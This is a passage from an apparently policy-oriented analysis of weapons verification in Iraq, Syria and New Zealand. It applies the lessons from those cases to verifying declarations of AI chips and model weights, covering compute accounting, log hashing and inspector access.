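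After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, still omitted its uranium enrichment program. In June, inspectors acting on intelligence from other governments photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site. Iraq admitted in July that the program existed.

Even this admission was incomplete. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash program to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, the same material that inspectors were checking.

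By 1997 the IAEA thought it had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear program and saw no sign that Iraq had kept a way to make nuclear weapons. This took six years, even with wide inspection rights and a large UN operation. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in late 2002. According to Kelley, Iraq then cooperated extensively and the agency thoroughly documented that no nuclear program remained. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003, and their own search afterward found no revived program.

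Inspectors had little reason to doubt Iraq's early declarations, which were wrong. By the time its declarations were closer to the truth, important governments no longer believed them. Kelley warns that other governments may not accept that a country has disarmed even when it has, which makes the inspectors' integrity especially important.

#### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA already had the right to demand a "special inspection" at an undeclared place. Kelley argues that it has in practice given up this right by hardly ever using it, naming Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993 as the exceptions. Demanding such an inspection can cause a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary.

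In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors broader rights in countries that accept it. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, traces the protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea.

The protocol extends declarations beyond nuclear material to a country's uranium mines, all buildings on its nuclear sites, its research on making and processing nuclear fuel, and its manufacture and export of certain specialized equipment. Analysts can therefore check more facts against one another. A country making parts for uranium centrifuges, for example, would have to explain where the centrifuges are.

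Inspectors can also visit any place on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. If the government can't provide access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighboring location. The government can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer.

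Inspectors can't search a whole country at will under the protocol. They mostly need a question or inconsistency to follow up, which often comes from satellite images or another government's intelligence. But requesting access under the protocol is less accusatory than demanding a special inspection, so it is easier to do.

Baker finds that safeguards with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations across the strongest nuclear verification systems, and that count leaves out any violations that remain secret. Governments with something to hide may also be less willing to accept the protocol. South Africa accepted it in September 2002, according to the Belfer Center, 11 years after its first inventory.

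### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The chemicals left the country in 2014 and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the convention, have verified that all 27 facilities were destroyed.

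A completion rate based on the declaration would therefore be 100%. But the OPCW soon found gaps, and President Bashar al-Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Continued attacks were the clearest evidence that the declaration was incomplete. After an investigation of three attacks in March 2017, the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons, but Syria didn't comply.

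Inspectors have raised 26 issues about Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014 and resolved seven, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its 152nd monthly report on the case. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. The report concludes that, after more than 12 years, the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

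A long series of amendments is hard to interpret. Each one makes a declaration more complete but also shows that the previous version was incomplete. An honest holder might file 20 amendments because it is still searching its files. If the amendments come only after inspectors have found something, the holder is probably admitting no more than it has to.

#### After the change of government

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government had much less reason to protect his secrets. It handed documents to the OPCW and gave it access to sites and former weapons experts. The OPCW then had information about more than 100 locations that may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

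In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's representative said there were more than 70 munitions, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In June Syria submitted three amendments to its declaration, bringing the total to at least 23. The amendments added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, according to Syria's foreign minister in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

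In August, Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs, which were unfilled but designed to carry chemical agents. Writing for the Syrian state news agency, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that this was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

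The OPCW's work is slow even with a cooperative government. Between March 2025 and May 2026 it visited just over 20 locations. At that pace, visiting 126 would take seven or eight years. Fighting in the region forced its staff to leave for several weeks in 2026. Land mines and damaged buildings make some sites hard to reach, and Assad's government hid or destroyed many records. The OPCW and the current government have since agreed to speed up the work.

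Evidence can also disappear after inspectors learn of it. The OPCW says that 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a location in the Aleppo area already reported to it, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Not everyone accepts what inspectors find. UN News' *Syria* reports that when the Security Council discussed the May discoveries, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organization had "long ago compromised itself".

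### New Zealand

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms the following month and bought them back from their owners between July and December. The law required owners to surrender the banned firearms, but they decided what to bring in.

Police collected about 56,000 firearms and paid roughly NZ$100 million in compensation. Owners had about 2,700 more modified so that they were legal to keep. To say what share of the banned guns this represented, police needed to know how many had existed before the ban. Estimates ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the share collected could be anywhere between:

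56,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 23%

56,000 ÷ 55,000 ≈ 102%

A rate above 100% is impossible, so either the lowest estimate was too low or some of the collected guns were not newly banned. Police can conclude from the result that at least about 56,000 guns existed, but they can't use it to choose between totals of 60,000 and 240,000. Owners may still have had a few thousand banned guns, or more than 180,000.

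The uncertainty arose because New Zealand began licensing gun owners in 1983 and stopped registering most rifles and shotguns. In 2019 police knew who the country's roughly 250,000 licensed owners were, but not which guns most of them had. The main exception was about 14,000 military-style weapons that required special permission and individual records, so police could contact owners who had not handed them in.

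In 2020, New Zealand's Auditor-General found that police had managed the six-month gun buyback effectively but that nobody knew how many banned firearms were still in the community. The buyback's completeness is still unknown. New Zealand did not open a register of all firearms until June 2023. The register may help with a future buyback, but an owner who illegally kept a banned gun in 2019 is unlikely to register it.

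### Four conditions for a convincing result

The cases differ in four conditions that affect how far anyone can trust a declaration. The table covers Iraq before the 1991 war and Syria under Assad, both periods when the government was concealing weapons.

| Condition | South Africa | Iraq | Syria | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known starting stock | Inspectors reconstructed it | No | No | Only for about 14,000 guns |
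| Surviving records | Plant records, but few weapons records | Hidden from inspectors | Hidden or destroyed | Few for most guns |
| Access beyond declared sites | Yes, on request | Very little | Limited | No general search |
| Holder wants to be believed | Yes, though it hid the weapons until 1993 | No | No | Varied between owners |

Four cases cannot show how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. A government that wants to be believed, for example, also keeps its records and opens its buildings to inspectors. The sample is biased too, because it leaves out any holder who concealed something successfully.

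#### A known starting stock

Chips could meet this condition better than South Africa's uranium did. If manufacturers opened their records, a verifier could start with a list of serial numbers instead of measuring a bulk material and reconstructing 15 years of production.

For chips that have already left the legal supply chain, the situation is closer to New Zealand's. Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Across that range, an amnesty that brought in 290,000 H100-equivalents could have collected anywhere from 18% to all of the smuggled total.

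Model weights have no starting stock of copies, but the South African method could help with the number of models. Compute accounting would take the place of the uranium balance. Suppose a firm ran 10,000 H100s for two years at 40% of full speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 63,072,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is enough to train at most 25 models of 10²⁵ FLOP each. If the firm can prove that it trained 20 such models, it could have trained no more than five more on those chips.

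The comparison with uranium fails for imports. Anyone importing enriched uranium has to transport it, and inspectors can look for shipping documents even if the government withholds them. But a firm can download a stolen model without using noticeable chip time.

#### Surviving records

South Africa's plant records happened to survive, but a chip authority could require companies to keep theirs. The most useful records would probably be manufacturers' test logs and the serial numbers of every chip sold, returned or destroyed. The authority should secure these before it announces a surrender, because after that some holders will have a reason to get rid of them. If a country scraps its chips before inviting inspectors, the inspectors may have only handwritten lists to work from.

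Digital records are in one respect easier to falsify than paper ones. A program can generate years of consistent server logs in minutes, whereas rewriting thousands of paper logs from the 1970s would take a lot of work, and the paper itself might reveal the forgery. Records from different companies are therefore better evidence than a larger number from one company. It would also help if companies regularly gave an authority hashes of their new logs, because this would expose any later rewriting.

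Hashes also ease the conflict between security and evidence that the IAEA team faced. Destroying a bomb's drawings removes a danger but also destroys evidence, whereas an authority can delete a dangerous model and keep its hash as evidence. But inspectors would then have no weights to compare with those of an altered copy, so the authority might want to keep the model in secure custody until it finished investigating.

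#### Access beyond declared sites

Inspectors could easily repeat the experience at Tuwaitha by counting every declared chip in one hall while the firm ran undeclared ones next door. A chip agreement could copy much of the Additional Protocol to prevent this. Holders would declare all the buildings on a site and report purchases of servers and cooling equipment, and inspectors could visit at short notice. Kelley's point about special inspections suggests that inspectors should use these rights from the start, on minor questions as well as serious ones, so that a request for access doesn't amount to an accusation.

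Chips are easy to move and don't leave the kind of traces that environmental sampling detects. In Syria, 75 cylinders disappeared from a known location. A few pallets of servers could disappear too, so inspectors would need to watch a suspected site while they negotiated access to it.

Wider access to buildings would help much less with weights, since a copy can be on a drive in an employee's home. Inspectors could learn more from questioning the people who had access to the file.

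#### A holder that wants to be believed

South Africa shows how much a willing holder can help, since its officials found and explained old records and opened buildings that inspectors had not known to ask about. But it also cooperated for more than a year while keeping its weapons program secret, so inspectors can't treat helpfulness about declared items as proof that nothing else exists. Iraq had the opposite problem in 2002 and 2003, when its cooperation, after a decade of concealment, convinced too few governments.

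A company may have good reasons to be open about its chips, for example if it wants permission to buy more, and it can probably trace most of them if it uses a single purchasing system. But a national declaration depends on many companies, and some may not report their chips, just as some gun owners did not hand in their guns. Even if the government is sincere, inspectors cannot assume that all of those companies told it the truth.

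Syria's case suggests that a change of control can be as useful as a new inspection method. The new owner of a data center company, or the administrator of a bankrupt one, may have little reason to hide what previous managers did. An authority could ask for a new declaration after every takeover and offer protection from penalties for earlier omissions. But the new management may not know about chips that its predecessors left out of the company's records, just as Syria's new government has had to search for Assad's weapons.

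For model weights, a holder's sincerity is weaker evidence of completeness, because even an honest developer can't account for a copy stolen without its knowledge. Investigators would have to look for these copies among former employees, customers and anyone else who had access.
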